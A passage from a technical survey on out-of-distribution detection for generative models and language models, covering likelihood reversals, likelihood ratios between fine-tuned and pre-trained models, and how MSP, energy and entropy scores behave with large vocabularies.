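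*The Signal in the Noise* (2026) uses more than one number to score an image. It converts the image into noise with a flow and tests how well the noise fits a Gaussian distribution. An unfamiliar image should produce noise that a Gaussian would rarely generate.

### Simple images and low variance

House numbers and digits are simpler than the photographs and clothes they beat, and *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection* (2021) notes that reversals are particularly common when the new data are simpler. The average log-likelihood of data from a distribution $q$ under a model $p$ shows why:

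$$\mathbb{E}_q[\log p(x)] = -\text{KL}(q \,\|\, p) - H(q).$$

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far $q$ is from the model, and $H(q)$ is the entropy of $q$, which is low for simple data. A source that always produces heads has a divergence of 51 from the 60% coin and an entropy of 0. The coin itself has a divergence of 0 and an entropy of 67. The average log-likelihood is therefore higher for the wrong source (−51) than for the coin itself (−67).

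Nalisnick and colleagues gave a related explanation for Glow. They approximated the log-density around the average image, assuming that both datasets have the same average, and obtained

$$\mathbb{E}_q[\log p] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{ID}}[\log p] \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{Tr}\big\{\nabla^2 \log p(x_0)\,(\Sigma_q - \Sigma_{\text{ID}})\big\}.$$

Here $x_0$ is the average image, the $\Sigma$ terms are the covariance matrices of the two datasets, and the second derivative measures how the log-density curves. If the log-density curves downwards, data that vary less have a higher average likelihood. Images of house numbers vary less than CIFAR-10 images in all three colour channels. The team confirmed the direction of the effect by moving pixel values towards grey, which raised the likelihood of both datasets.

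Nalisnick and colleagues acknowledge that the approximation is crude. Its prediction that house numbers receive higher likelihoods than in-distribution images, whatever the model's weights, applies only to a restricted version of Glow that stretches every image by the same factor when mapping it to noise. The reversal did occur in that version.

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2020), in *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data*, add that flows learn local pixel correlations and transformations from images to noise that are not specific to the training images. Smooth areas are easy to predict from neighbouring pixels in almost any picture, so a simple image can get a high likelihood whatever it shows.

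If simplicity is the problem, a detector can correct for it. *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models* (2019) subtracts the size of the image after lossless compression, $L(x)$, in bits:

$$S(x) = -\log_2 p(x) - L(x).$$

A digit on a black background needs few bits under the model but also compresses to very few, so it loses its advantage. The correction can go wrong in the other direction. *Out-of-distribution Detection via Frequency-regularized Generative Models* (2022) tested it on a VAE trained on Fashion-MNIST and obtained these AUROCs:

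| OOD images | Plain likelihood | Corrected for complexity |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 0.165 | 0.932 |
| Japanese characters (KMNIST) | 0.630 | 0.629 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.000 | 0.905 |
| Scenes (LSUN) | 1.000 | 0.508 |
| Random noise | 1.000 | 0.490 |

Simplicity accounts for much of the reversal in which out-of-distribution images receive higher likelihoods than in-distribution ones, but correcting for it moves the errors to complex images instead of eliminating them. Noise, for example, is very unlikely under the model but barely compresses, so subtracting its compressed size from its negative log-likelihood removes the signal that it is out-of-distribution.

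### Errors in the model

Zhang and colleagues reject the typical-set explanation, at least as an account of the true data distribution, because it requires house numbers to be possible but extremely rare draws from the distribution behind CIFAR-10. They find this implausible, since nobody would expect to draw a house number even with unlimited samples. If house numbers are impossible under that distribution, a perfect model would give them zero likelihood, and plain likelihood would detect all of them. The failure must then come from errors in the learned model.

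They add two arguments against letting the distributions overlap. The first is that no detector can be perfect if the distributions overlap. This is true, but the unavoidable error can be negligible. For example, the 60% coin produces all heads with a probability of about $10^{-22}$.

They also argue that a wrong model can then detect better than a perfect one. In the coin example, a perfect model gives the all-heads sequence the highest probability, so its AUROC against a source that always produces heads is practically 0. A model that wrongly puts the chance of heads at 40% gives the all-heads sequence a log-probability of −92 and typical sequences about −75, so its AUROC is practically 1. If overlap is common, building more accurate generative models may not improve detection.

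A tiny modeling error can give OOD images a higher likelihood than ID images. Suppose ID images are spread evenly over $10^{30}$ possibilities, and a model puts one millionth of its probability evenly on $10^{10}$ OOD images. Each ID image then has a probability of about $10^{-30}$, while each OOD image has a probability of $10^{-16}$, which is $10^{14}$ times higher. Yet the model generates an OOD image only about once in a million samples, and the error lowers the average log-likelihood of ID images by only about a millionth of a nat. Zhang and colleagues likewise report that a model can produce good samples and have a good likelihood on held-out data but still fail at OOD detection.

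This example also shows that the two explanations are compatible. The OOD images have a high likelihood under the model but lie outside its typical set, so a typicality test can reject them even though their high likelihood results from an error. Zhang and colleagues suggest that methods inspired by typical sets may work for this reason.

Model error is the more convincing explanation for CIFAR-10 and house numbers. But text distributions plausibly overlap, because a newsgroup post can quote a film review word for word. If they do, even a perfect language model could rank an unfamiliar text too high.

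### Densities change with the coordinates

Le Lan and Dinh object that even a perfect density model cannot determine which inputs are outliers, because densities depend on how one describes the input. If $y = f(x)$ is a reversible change of coordinates, then

$$p_Y(y) = \frac{p_X(x)}{\lvert \det \partial f / \partial x \rvert}.$$

The denominator measures how much $f$ stretches space around $x$. For example, suppose a brightness $x$ between 0 and 1 has density $2x$. The density is 1.8 at $x = 0.9$ and 0.2 at $x = 0.1$, so the darker value looks more unusual. Recording $y = x^4$ instead keeps the same information but changes the density to $1/(2x^2)$, which is about 0.6 for the bright value and 50 for the dark one. The brighter value now looks more unusual, although the underlying distribution of brightness is the same.

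Stretching a region lowers the density there but enlarges the region by the same factor, so its probability does not change. The objection does not affect discrete sequences, because each sequence has a probability rather than a density. Renumbering the tokens in a vocabulary leaves the probability of each text unchanged.

Moving from image densities to token probabilities removes the dependence on coordinates but leaves the other problems. The coin sequences and the pixel values that PixelCNN predicts are also discrete, yet in both examples OOD inputs have higher probabilities than ID ones.

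### The likelihood ratio

If the OOD distribution $q$ were known, the best possible score would be the ratio of the two likelihoods. This is the Neyman–Pearson lemma: for any permitted rate of false alarms, a threshold on

$$\text{LLR}(x) = \log \frac{p(x)}{q(x)}$$

catches the largest share of OOD inputs. A change of coordinates divides both densities by the same factor, so it cancels in the ratio, which meets Le Lan and Dinh's objection for continuous data too.

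Using plain likelihood amounts to assuming that $q$ is uniform. For the coin, this means comparing with a fair coin, which gives every sequence the same probability and so leaves the ranking unchanged. Comparing with a coin that lands heads 90% of the time gives a log ratio of −41 for all heads and 31 for a sequence with 60 heads, which ranks them correctly. The comparison distribution has to resemble the OOD source more than a uniform distribution does, but it doesn't have to match it exactly.

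Ren, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, obtain a comparison distribution without any OOD training data. They assume that an input has a background part $x_B$, with general statistics that many inputs share, and a semantic part $x_S$ with the patterns specific to the ID data. If the two parts are independent,

$$\log\frac{p(x)}{p_0(x)} = \log\frac{p(x_B)}{p_0(x_B)} + \log\frac{p(x_S)}{p_0(x_S)}.$$

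The model $p_0$ has the same architecture as $p$ but is trained on copies of the training data in which random changes have destroyed most of the specific patterns. Both models should predict the background about equally well, so the first term is close to zero and the second remains. Relative Mahalanobis distance similarly cancels shared directions in feature space.

In images, the background's effect on likelihood was easy to see. PixelCNN++, an improved PixelCNN, was trained on Fashion-MNIST, and the likelihood it gave an image correlated at 0.85 with the image's share of black pixels. Images of digits have more black background than images of clothes. The likelihood ratio raised the AUROC for detecting digits from 0.089 to 0.994. For a model trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on house numbers, it raised the AUROC from 0.095 to 0.931.

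These gains do not hold for every model and dataset. With the VAE trained on Fashion-MNIST, a likelihood ratio detected digits with an AUROC of 0.864 but house numbers with an AUROC of only 0.546. Plain likelihood had reached 0.998 on house numbers.

### Bacterial DNA

Ren and colleagues designed their method for a more practical problem. A classifier that identifies bacteria from DNA in a blood sample will receive DNA from undescribed species, which are estimated to account for 60% to 80% of genomic sequences. The team used ten classes of bacteria discovered before 2011 as ID data, 60 classes discovered from 2011 to 2016 for tuning, and 60 later classes as OOD test data. Each input was a DNA fragment of 250 bases (A, C, G or T).

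An autoregressive network trained on known classes of bacteria gave overlapping likelihoods for known and new classes. The likelihood depended heavily on GC-content, the percentage of letters that are G or C. GC-content ranges from 16.5% to 75% across bacteria, but related groups tend to have similar values, so it is a poor guide to whether a fragment comes from a known class. The background model was trained on sequences with random mutations, usually at 10% to 20% of positions. Dividing the first network's likelihood by the background model's gave a ratio that was nearly independent of GC-content.

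| Score | AUROC on new bacteria |
|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.525 |
| Plain likelihood | 0.626 |
| MSP | 0.634 |
| MSP, average of 20 classifiers | 0.695 |
| ODIN, adapted to DNA | 0.697 |
| Likelihood ratio, mutations only | 0.732 |
| Likelihood ratio, mutations and a penalty on large weights | 0.755 |

The likelihood ratio beat every alternative, but it still misranked about one in four pairs of known and unknown examples. New classes genetically farther from the known ones were easier to detect. The result also depended on tuning with other unknown bacteria, which were available because bacteria can be separated by discovery date.

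### The ratio of two language models

A fine-tuned language model comes with a ready-made comparison, the pre-trained model it started from. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector*, use the pre-trained model as a stand-in for the OOD distribution, on the grounds that it has learned from a very broad sample of human language. For a text of $T$ tokens, the log-ratio is

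$$R(x) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log\frac{p_{\text{fine}}(x_t \mid x_{<t})}{p_{\text{pre}}(x_t \mid x_{<t})}.$$

The pre-trained and fine-tuned models predict common words and grammar about equally well, so those tokens contribute little to the score. Tokens that fine-tuning has made more predictable raise the score. Zhang and colleagues put the pre-trained model's likelihood in the numerator instead, which only reverses the sign.

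In the main test, the ID data were posts from 20 Newsgroups, a collection of online discussions. The table gives AUROCs for Llama-2-7B, a language model with seven billion parameters:

| OOD texts | Plain likelihood | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (sentences from film reviews) | 0.008 | 1.000 |
| Multi30K (image captions) | 0.002 | 1.000 |
| RTE (short passages with a claim to check) | 0.063 | 1.000 |
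| IMDB (full film reviews) | 0.755 | 1.000 |

Plain likelihood ranked nearly every SST-2 sentence as more familiar than nearly every newsgroup post, a more complete reversal than the one on house numbers, and the likelihood ratio corrected it. These datasets are not very difficult, though. An earlier method based on distances between features from RoBERTa, an older and smaller text model, also scored 1.000 on SST-2 and 0.990 on IMDB.

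### The effect of text length

Images in a dataset usually have the same number of pixels, but texts differ in length, and every additional token multiplies the probability by a number below one. Suppose a newsgroup post has 200 tokens and costs the model 2 nats per token, while a film-review sentence has 20 tokens at 4 nats each. (The cost of a token is its negative log-probability.)

| | Newsgroup post | Film-review sentence |
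|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 200 | 20 |
| Nats per token | 2 | 4 |
| Total log-likelihood | −400 | −80 |
| Perplexity | 7.4 | 54.6 |

Zhang and colleagues noticed that the newsgroup posts were much longer than the texts in SST-2 and RTE, and concluded that language models tend to give shorter texts a higher likelihood regardless of their meaning. A short sentence can have a higher total likelihood than a long post even when the model predicts the post's tokens far better on average.

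The results fit this explanation. Plain likelihood failed almost completely on short sentences and captions but reached 0.755 on full film reviews, which are much longer. However, Zhang and colleagues did not test the effect of length on its own. They also did not report the likelihood per token, which would have shown how much of the reversal disappears after normalizing for length.

Dividing by length would correct the example above but would not solve the problem of simple inputs. A text that repeats one sentence many times becomes very easy to predict, so it has a high log-likelihood per token, just as a plain grey image has a high log-likelihood per pixel.

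Length distorts the ratio less because its terms can be positive or negative. If fine-tuning lowers the post's negative log-likelihood from 2.5 to 2 nats per token and raises the film-review sentence's from 3.9 to 4, the post scores 100 and the sentence scores −2. But length can still distort the ranking. A 400-token OOD text that fine-tuning makes more predictable by 0.1 nats per token scores 40, while a 20-token ID text that becomes more predictable by 0.5 nats per token scores only 10. Dividing the ratio by the number of tokens would rank these two correctly.

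### Near-OOD requests and spam

Differences in length matter less when both groups consist of short requests to a digital assistant. Zhang and colleagues used three such datasets, in which the OOD requests concern tasks outside the known set. For SNIPS, for example, they held out requests about the weather and restaurant bookings. The AUROCs are again for Llama-2-7B, except in the last column, which gives a Mahalanobis detector that uses the ID class labels:

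| Dataset | Plain likelihood | Likelihood ratio | Mahalanobis, with labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROSTD | 0.960 | 0.994 | 0.998 |
| SNIPS | 0.912 | 0.993 | 0.978 |
| CLINC150 | 0.821 | 0.917 | 0.982 |

Plain likelihood works reasonably well here, and the ratio improves on it in all three cases. On CLINC150, whose known requests fall into 150 classes, the detector that uses labels is clearly better. Zhang and colleagues suggest this is because the many classes give it far more information about what is familiar.

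They also argue that the ratio needs large models, because an earlier study with GPT-2 found that it performed worse than a method based on contrastive training. But model size made little difference in their own tests. On CLINC150, the AUROC was 0.917 with 7 billion parameters and 0.915 with 13 billion.

The likelihood ratio can perform worse than plain likelihood when the pre-trained model is a poor stand-in for the OOD data. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on legitimate messages only and treated spam as OOD. Compared with plain likelihood, the ratio raised the AUROC from 0.721 to 0.991 on Enron emails but lowered it from 0.960 to 0.866 on text messages. Spammers often deliberately misspell words to get past filters. Both the pre-trained and fine-tuned models assign these spellings low probability, so the ratio cancels the signal that makes plain likelihood effective.

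When the team fine-tuned the comparison model on spam, the AUROC for text messages rose to 1.000. This is expected from the Neyman–Pearson lemma, but such fine-tuning requires examples of the inputs to be detected.

### Questions outside a model's field

A specialised chatbot could use the likelihood ratio to decline questions outside its field. Short questions contain little evidence, so Zhang and colleagues let the fine-tuned model answer first and then scored the answer as well, which can reveal a mismatch that the question alone does not. For example, when MetaMath, a version of Llama 2 fine-tuned on mathematics, was asked whether the US has nuclear power plants, it calculated the percentage of states that have them and answered "30".

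They compared likelihood ratios for the question, the answer alone, both together, and the answer given the question. The ID questions came from mathematics problems (MATH), legal cases (CaseHOLD) and medical research (PubMedQA), and each field had its own fine-tuned seven-billion-parameter model. The OOD questions came from SQuAD 2.0, which tests reading comprehension, and PIQA, which tests everyday physical reasoning.

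| ID and OOD questions | Question | Answer | Both | Answer given question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, SQuAD 2.0 | 0.214 | 0.638 | 0.653 | 0.739 |
| MATH, PIQA | 0.968 | 0.921 | 0.987 | 0.988 |
| CaseHOLD, SQuAD 2.0 | 0.246 | 0.908 | 0.205 | 0.392 |
| CaseHOLD, PIQA | 0.924 | 0.992 | 0.854 | 0.005 |
| PubMedQA, SQuAD 2.0 | 0.902 | 0.794 | 0.897 | 0.576 |

The ratio for the answer given the question works best for mathematics, and the ratio for the question alone works best in the medical example. These results do not support Zhang and colleagues' conclusion that the answer's own ratio consistently outperforms the others. That ratio is the safest choice because it is the only one of the four that stays above chance in every row, but with a larger version of MetaMath it fell to 0.496 on another set of mathematics problems.

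The score of 0.005 in the legal example means the ranking is almost perfectly reversed. Flipping the sign would fix it but would ruin the score for mathematics, and an operator without OOD questions cannot tell which sign to use.

### What the ratio requires

The operator needs token probabilities from both models, and a service that returns only text does not provide them. Running both models also roughly doubles the computation needed to score a text. The method needs no further training if the fine-tuned model already exists, and many organisations that adapt open models have both models.

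The harder requirement is a base model that predicts unfamiliar text at least as well as the fine-tuned model does, but predicts ID text less well. If pre-training already covered the ID material thoroughly, fine-tuning may change little, and the ratio will be close to zero for both familiar and unfamiliar text.

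## From a thousand classes to a vocabulary of a hundred thousand tokens

MSP and the energy score need only one language model, while the likelihood ratio needs two. But researchers developed MSP and the energy score on classifiers with ten to a thousand classes, and image experiments suggest that both work less well as the number of classes grows.

### More classes, worse detection

In *MOS*, Huang and Li (2021) trained a large image classifier, ResNetv2-101, on random subsets of ImageNet-1K with 50 to 1,000 classes and 700 images per class. Their OOD images were plants from iNaturalist, natural scenes from SUN and Places, and textures. The average share of OOD images that MSP accepted as ID (FPR95) rose from 17.3% with 50 classes to 76.9% with 1,000.

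The increase was steeper when the total amount of training data stayed the same. With 35,000 images in all, the 50-class network had 700 images per class and the 1,000-class network had 35. On Places, the FPR95 of MSP rose from 14.5% to 88.0%.

Huang and Li attribute the increase to the larger set of known classes, which leaves more ways for an image to be OOD and makes the boundary around the known classes more complex. With more classes, similar classes also split the probability between them, and an unfamiliar image is more likely to resemble at least one known class. Some of the increase comes from mislabeled test images, such as the hayfields mentioned earlier. A random set of 50 classes has only a 5% chance of containing "hay", so a confident answer of "hay" counts as a detection failure mostly for networks trained on more classes. Mislabeled images can't be the main cause, though,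 because the FPR95 of MSP also tripled, from 21.0% to 63.4%, on the iNaturalist plants, where Bitterwolf and colleagues found very few known objects.

### Groups with an "others" class

Huang and Li address this by dividing the classes into groups and giving each group its own softmax. They used eight groups from the ImageNet taxonomy, such as animals, plants and artifacts, and added a class called "others" to each. During training, a picture of a dog is labeled "dog" in the animal group and "others" in the remaining seven. Every training image therefore serves as an outlier for most of the groups, so the method needs no outside data.

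An OOD image should look like "others" to every group, while an ID image should have a low "others" probability in the group it belongs to. The score is therefore the smallest of these probabilities,

$$S_{\text{MOS}}(x) = \min_{k}\, p^{k}_{\text{others}}(x),$$

which is higher for OOD images. (Huang and Li add a minus sign to reverse the direction.) If a dog has "others" probabilities of 0.1, 0.98 and 0.99 in three groups, its score is 0.1. An unfamiliar object with 0.90, 0.85 and 0.95 scores 0.85.

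On the full ImageNet-1K, this score had an average FPR95 of 40.0%, compared with 77.0% for MSP and 71.0% for the energy score. The best earlier method, which compares an image's softmax output with a typical output for each class, reached 54.3%. Classification accuracy hardly changed (75.16% compared with 75.20%). Textures were an exception, because the grouped score accepted 60.4% of them and the earlier method only 49.7%.

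The benefit depended on the number of groups and on what they contained. These are average FPR95 figures:

| Number of groups | Grouped by taxonomy | Grouped by similar features | Random groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 52.8% | 53.1% | 66.4% |
| 8 | 40.0% | 58.8% | 68.3% |
| 36 | 42.3% | 67.0% | 67.0% |
| 225 | 67.8% | 71.5% | 75.9% |
| 789 | 81.4% | 78.5% | 80.9% |

Dividing the 1,000 classes into eight random groups left about 125 classes in each softmax but improved on MSP by less than nine points, while eight meaningful groups improved on it by 37. Grouping related classes evidently helps much more than reducing the number of classes in each softmax.

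The method seems unlikely to carry over to tokens. An unfamiliar image belongs to none of the groups, but the next token of an unfamiliar text is still in the vocabulary and so belongs to one of them. A language model trained with "others" classes would learn which group the next token comes from, not whether the text is familiar.

### How a long tail can swamp a high logit

The effect of the softmax itself is easier to isolate with invented logits. Suppose one class has a logit of 8 and all the others have a logit of 0. The table compares this output with a flat one, in which every logit is 0:

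| Classes | MSP | Energy score | Energy score of flat output | Difference in energy score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.997 | 8.00 | 2.30 | 5.70 |
| 1,000 | 0.749 | 8.29 | 6.91 | 1.38 |
| 128,000 | 0.023 | 11.78 | 11.76 | 0.02 |

If one logit is 8 and the rest are 0, the softmax gives the leading class 99.7% of the probability when there are 10 classes, but only about 2% when there are 128,000 tokens. This is because the exponential of 8 is about 2,981, and each of the other logits adds 1 to the softmax's denominator. The energy score is also insensitive to a single large logit in a vocabulary of this size. Raising one logit from 0 to 8 adds 0.02 to the score, whereas raising all the others by just 0.1 would add about 0.10.

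This illustrates a risk and does not measure any real model. Training lowers the tail's probability, because the loss falls whenever probability moves from the wrong tokens to the right one. The required gap between the top logit and the others grows only with the logarithm of the number of classes. For an MSP of 0.9, it is 4.4 with ten classes, 9.1 with a thousand and 14.0 with 128,000. The danger is that a model suppresses the tail less reliably on unfamiliar text than on familiar text, or that small changes across thousands of irrelevant tokens hide a change in the few plausible ones.

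The maximum logit doesn't use the sum, and is 8 in every row of the table. But the maximum of a set of noisy values also rises with the size of the set. If the tail logits varied randomly with a standard deviation of 1, the largest of them would typically be about 1.5 with ten classes, 3.2 with a thousand and 4.4 with 128,000. Another option is to ignore most of the tail. In *From Out-of-Distribution Detection to Hallucination Detection*, Liu, Pourreza and colleagues (2026) found a small gain from limiting a distance-based score to the 1,000 most likely tokens.

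### Several tokens can be right

An image of a frog has one correct label in CIFAR-10, so a good classifier can give that label nearly all of the probability. Text often has several acceptable continuations. *Linguistic Collapse* (Wu and Papyan, 2024) studied models trained on TinyStories, a collection of simple synthetic stories. More than half of its sequences begin with "Once upon a time", but a comma follows the phrase in only three-quarters of those. A perfect model would therefore have an MSP of about 0.75 after this phrase, even though it is very common in the training data.

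This uncertainty is a property of the language, and more training cannot remove it. An OOD detector needs to detect the uncertainty that comes from having seen too little similar text. MSP does not distinguish between the two, so a low value may mean that the text is unfamiliar or only that a sentence has just begun.

High confidence can also be misleading. In *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-2 Small, an early language model, 100-token passages of web text, each repeated once. The model's predictions became much more confident and more accurate in the second copy, because it could use what had followed each token the first time. A repeated passage of nonsense could therefore score as familiar under MSP, just as it can under a likelihood score.

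### Common and rare tokens

CIFAR-10 and ImageNet have roughly equal numbers of images per class, but token counts are far less even. In Wu and Papyan's data, the 29,233 tokens that appeared averaged 16,000 occurrences each, with a standard deviation of more than 32,000.

This changes what an uninformed prediction looks like. An image classifier that has no information about an image should give every class the same probability, and Outlier Exposure trains it to do so. A language model that has no information about the context does better to give each token a probability that matches its overall frequency. Stolfo and colleagues found that the output of Pythia 410M, whose training data are public, tended to be closer to these overall frequencies when its predictions were less certain.

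Suppose token frequencies follow Zipf's law, under which the second most common token occurs half as often as the most common, the third a third as often, and so on. In a vocabulary of 128,000, always predicting these frequencies gives an MSP of 0.08, about 10,000 times higher than the 0.000008 of a flat output. It is also higher than the 0.023 in the earlier example, where one token had a clear lead. The model seldom produces a flat output, so an operator who relies on one to recognize unfamiliar text will seldom see that sign.

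Uneven frequencies also affect the energy score. *TriScore* (2026), which proposes a detector for image classifiers, points out that some classes have larger logits than others on ID data even when an image offers no more evidence for them. Its energy score therefore uses centred logits. It subtracts each class's average logit, measured on ID data, before taking the log-sum:

$$\tilde{f}_k = f_k - \bar{f}_k, \qquad S(x) = \log\sum_k \exp(\tilde{f}_k).$$

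The benefit can be seen in a vocabulary of two tokens, in which the common token has an average logit of 10 and the rare one −2. If the context raises the rare token's logit to 6 and leaves the common token's at 10, the ordinary energy score rises by only 0.02, while the centred score rises from 0.69 to 8.00.

With a full vocabulary, however, centring could recreate the tail problem. It moves every token's average logit to zero, so the rare tokens that training had pushed down would regain their influence. If all 128,000 tokens were near their averages, their total would be close to that of the flat output in the table above, and a single token 8 above its average would again barely change the score. A correction that suits a thousand classes may need a limit on the number of tokens before it can help a language model.

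### More tokens than feature dimensions

The output head of a language model also has a different shape from that of most image classifiers. A ResNet-50 has about twice as many features as classes, while GPT-2 Small turns 768 features into 50,257 logits. This rules out neural collapse in its classical form, which requires the $K$ class means to have equal lengths and equal, maximal angles. Such vectors need at least $K-1$ dimensions, or 50,256 for GPT-2's tokens. Three of them fit in a plane, pointing to the corners of a triangle, but a fourth needs a third dimension.

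Collapse has other preconditions that text doesn't meet. Papyan and colleagues observed it after training error had reached zero, with balanced classes and one label per image. A language model cannot reach zero error when the same context continues in different ways, and developers rarely train on the same text more than a few times.

Wu and Papyan looked for weaker forms of collapse in models with 3.4 to 205 million parameters. They treated each token as a class, consisting of the features from which the model had to predict that token. Larger and longer-trained models had less variation within classes. Their class means also spread more evenly over a sphere, which is the closest alternative when there are too many classes for the angles to be equal. The token with the nearest class mean matched the output head's prediction far more often than chance, and more so in larger models.

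Alignment between the output head's weight vectors and the class means, however, did not develop with scale. Detectors such as NCI and fDBD rely on that alignment, so they lose part of their theoretical support in a language model, although they may still work. These models were tiny by current standards and were trained on very simple text, so the result is only suggestive for larger ones.

The logits of an image classifier discard part of its feature vector. A language model that computes 50,257 logits from 768 feature values discards little, because the logits nearly determine those values. This is an advantage for a detector that uses the full set of logits, but MSP and the energy score lose the information when they reduce the logits to one number.

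### Neurons that adjust confidence

Stolfo and colleagues found that in GPT-2 Small, about a dozen directions in the 768-dimensional input to the output head nevertheless have almost no effect on the logits. They also found neurons in the last layer that write strongly into these same directions. They call them entropy neurons, after the usual measure of how spread out a prediction is.

The neurons work through layer normalisation, a step just before the output head that rescales the model's internal vector to a fixed size. Suppose the part of the vector that affects the logits has length 3. If an entropy neuron adds a component of length 4 at right angles to it, the whole vector has length 5. Rescaling then leaves the useful part at 60% of the size it would otherwise have had, and all the logits shrink by the same factor:

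| | Logits | MSP | Energy score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the neuron | (10, 5, 0) | 0.993 | 10.01 |
| With the neuron | (6, 3, 0) | 0.950 | 6.05 |

The top token is the same, but the model is less confident. This is equivalent to raising the temperature, except that the network sets the temperature separately for each token. The energy score changes by almost 4 even though the ranking of the tokens stays the same.

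To test the mechanism, Stolfo and colleagues replaced a neuron's activation with its average and measured the change in the model's loss, once with the rescaling allowed to change and once with it held fixed. For 100 random neurons, the two results were about the same. For six entropy neurons, holding the rescaling fixed removed much of the effect on the loss, and in some cases most of it. Stolfo and colleagues also found entropy neurons in other model families, including the seven-billion-parameter Llama 2.

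Such neurons can help or harm an OOD detector. One in GPT-2 Small slightly raises the loss on correct predictions but prevents large losses when the model is confidently wrong. If it also became active on unfamiliar text, it would lower MSP there, which would help the detector. But it also became active on the repeated passages described above, where limiting its activation lowered the entropy of the predictions by up to 70%. It therefore makes the model less confident where its predictions are usually right. Stolfo and colleagues did not test OOD detection, so their results don't show which effect is larger.

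They also identified neurons that move the output towards or away from the overall token frequencies. One of these, in Pythia 410M, lowered confidence by suppressing common tokens and promoting rare ones. This is the reverse of what one would expect, and suggests the model otherwise predicts common tokens more often than they occur.

Layer normalisation also puts an upper limit on every logit, however extreme the input, because it fixes the size of the vector that enters the output head. The unlimited growth in Hein and colleagues' theorem therefore cannot occur in a model built this way.

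### When training fixes the energy score

As noted earlier, ordinary training leaves the general level of the logits free. A developer can remove this freedom with a penalty known as z-loss, which adds a small multiple of the squared energy score to the loss for the correct token $y$:

$$-\log p_y + \lambda\Big(\log\sum_k \exp(f_k)\Big)^2.$$

The penalty is smallest when the energy score is zero. If training kept the score at zero on all inputs, the score could not distinguish in-distribution inputs from out-of-distribution ones. The maximum logit would also become redundant, because it would equal the logarithm of MSP.

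The z-loss penalty acts only on training text, so the energy score might still drift in either direction on unfamiliar text. A detector would then have to flag scores far from zero, instead of relying on familiar inputs to score higher. Liu, Owens and colleagues did nearly the opposite of z-loss when they fine-tuned image classifiers to give ID and OOD images different energy levels.

### Next-token entropy as an OOD score

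MSP uses only the top token's probability. The entropy of the next-token distribution uses all of them:

$$H = -\sum_k p_k \log p_k = S_E - \sum_k p_k f_k.$$

Entropy is zero when one token has all the probability and largest when the output is flat. The second form shows that entropy is the energy score minus the probability-weighted average logit. Adding the same constant to every logit therefore leaves entropy unchanged, as it does MSP. The tail can still dominate the entropy. In the example with 128,000 tokens, raising one logit to 8 lowers the entropy only from 11.76 to 11.60.

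Li (2025), in *Bayesian Mixture-of-Experts*, a master's thesis, tested entropy on a three-billion-parameter Granite model from IBM. In a mixture-of-experts model, a small component called a router sends each token to a few of many sub-networks. Li fine-tuned the model on OpenBookQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about elementary science, and treated other question sets as OOD. The table gives the AUROC of next-token entropy with the standard router, and with the most successful of Li's Bayesian routers, which averages over random variations in the routing:

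| OOD questions | Standard router | Bayesian router |
|---|---|---|
| School science, easy (ARC-Easy) | 0.611 | 0.613 |
| School science, hard (ARC-Challenge) | 0.687 | 0.713 |
| Medicine (MedMCQA) | 0.762 | 0.853 |
| Professional law (MMLU) | 0.783 | 0.843 |

Entropy carries some information about familiarity, and more for distant subjects than for close ones. But the standard model still ranked law questions wrongly about one time in five, even though law has little in common with elementary science.

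The result may partly reflect how hard the medical questions are. When Li fine-tuned the model on them, it answered 55% correctly, compared with 75% for OpenBookQA. Entropy on medicine may therefore be high because the model can't answer the question, whether or not the question is unlike its training data. Detecting this is useful to an operator, but it is error detection rather than out-of-distribution detection. The test is also weak evidence about free text, because a model fine-tuned on multiple-choice questions probably puts nearly all its probability on the few answer options, so the rest of the vocabulary hardly affects the entropy.

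### Energy scores on language models

The clearest test of energy as an OOD score comes from the first LLaMA models, which are now several generations old. Liu, Zhan and colleagues (2023), in *How Good Are LLMs at Out-of-Distribution Detection?*, used them as text classifiers. To compute MSP and the energy score, they kept only the first token of each class name, such as "posi" for "positive", which reduces the vocabulary to a handful of classes. These are the AUROCs without any fine-tuning. In the first two rows the OOD texts come from other datasets, and in the last two from request types in the same field that were held out:

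| ID texts | MSP, 7B | Energy, 7B | MSP, 65B | Energy, 65B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film-review sentences | 0.905 | 0.368 | 0.776 | 0.544 |
| Newsgroup posts | 0.441 | 0.571 | 0.616 | 0.508 |
| Banking requests | 0.720 | 0.722 | 0.823 | 0.826 |
| Travel requests | 0.584 | 0.637 | 0.739 | 0.755 |

The labels 7B and 65B give the number of parameters in billions. With the larger model, the energy score did no better than chance on newsgroup posts. With the smaller one, it ranked most film reviews as less familiar than the OOD texts. The score excluded the long tail of tokens, so the tail cannot explain these results. The energy score changes when all the logits shift by the same amount, but MSP does not. MSP did far better than energy on film reviews, which suggests that the overall level of the logits differed between datasets for reasons unrelated to the classes.

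A Mahalanobis distance computed from the same models' features separated the texts well, with an AUROC of at least 0.895 in every row. An untuned model is also unlikely to continue a newsgroup post with the name of its topic, so the logits for class names may be a poor signal for out-of-distribution detection.

More recent papers use energy for a different purpose, to detect wrong or weak answers. They also tend to define it as the negative logit of a single token, with no sum over the vocabulary. *Semantic Energy* (2025) averages this quantity over an answer and combines it across sampled answers with the same meaning to detect hallucinations, which are fluent but false statements. *Do LLMs Know a Good Hypothesis When They See One?* (2026) ranks scientific hypotheses by their raw logits and reports that this works better than asking a model to judge them. It argues that normalising over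 the full vocabulary can compress or distort the useful signal. The arithmetic of the tail supports this argument, but the LLaMA results show a drawback of skipping normalisation, since raw logits also contain shifts unrelated to the input's quality or familiarity.

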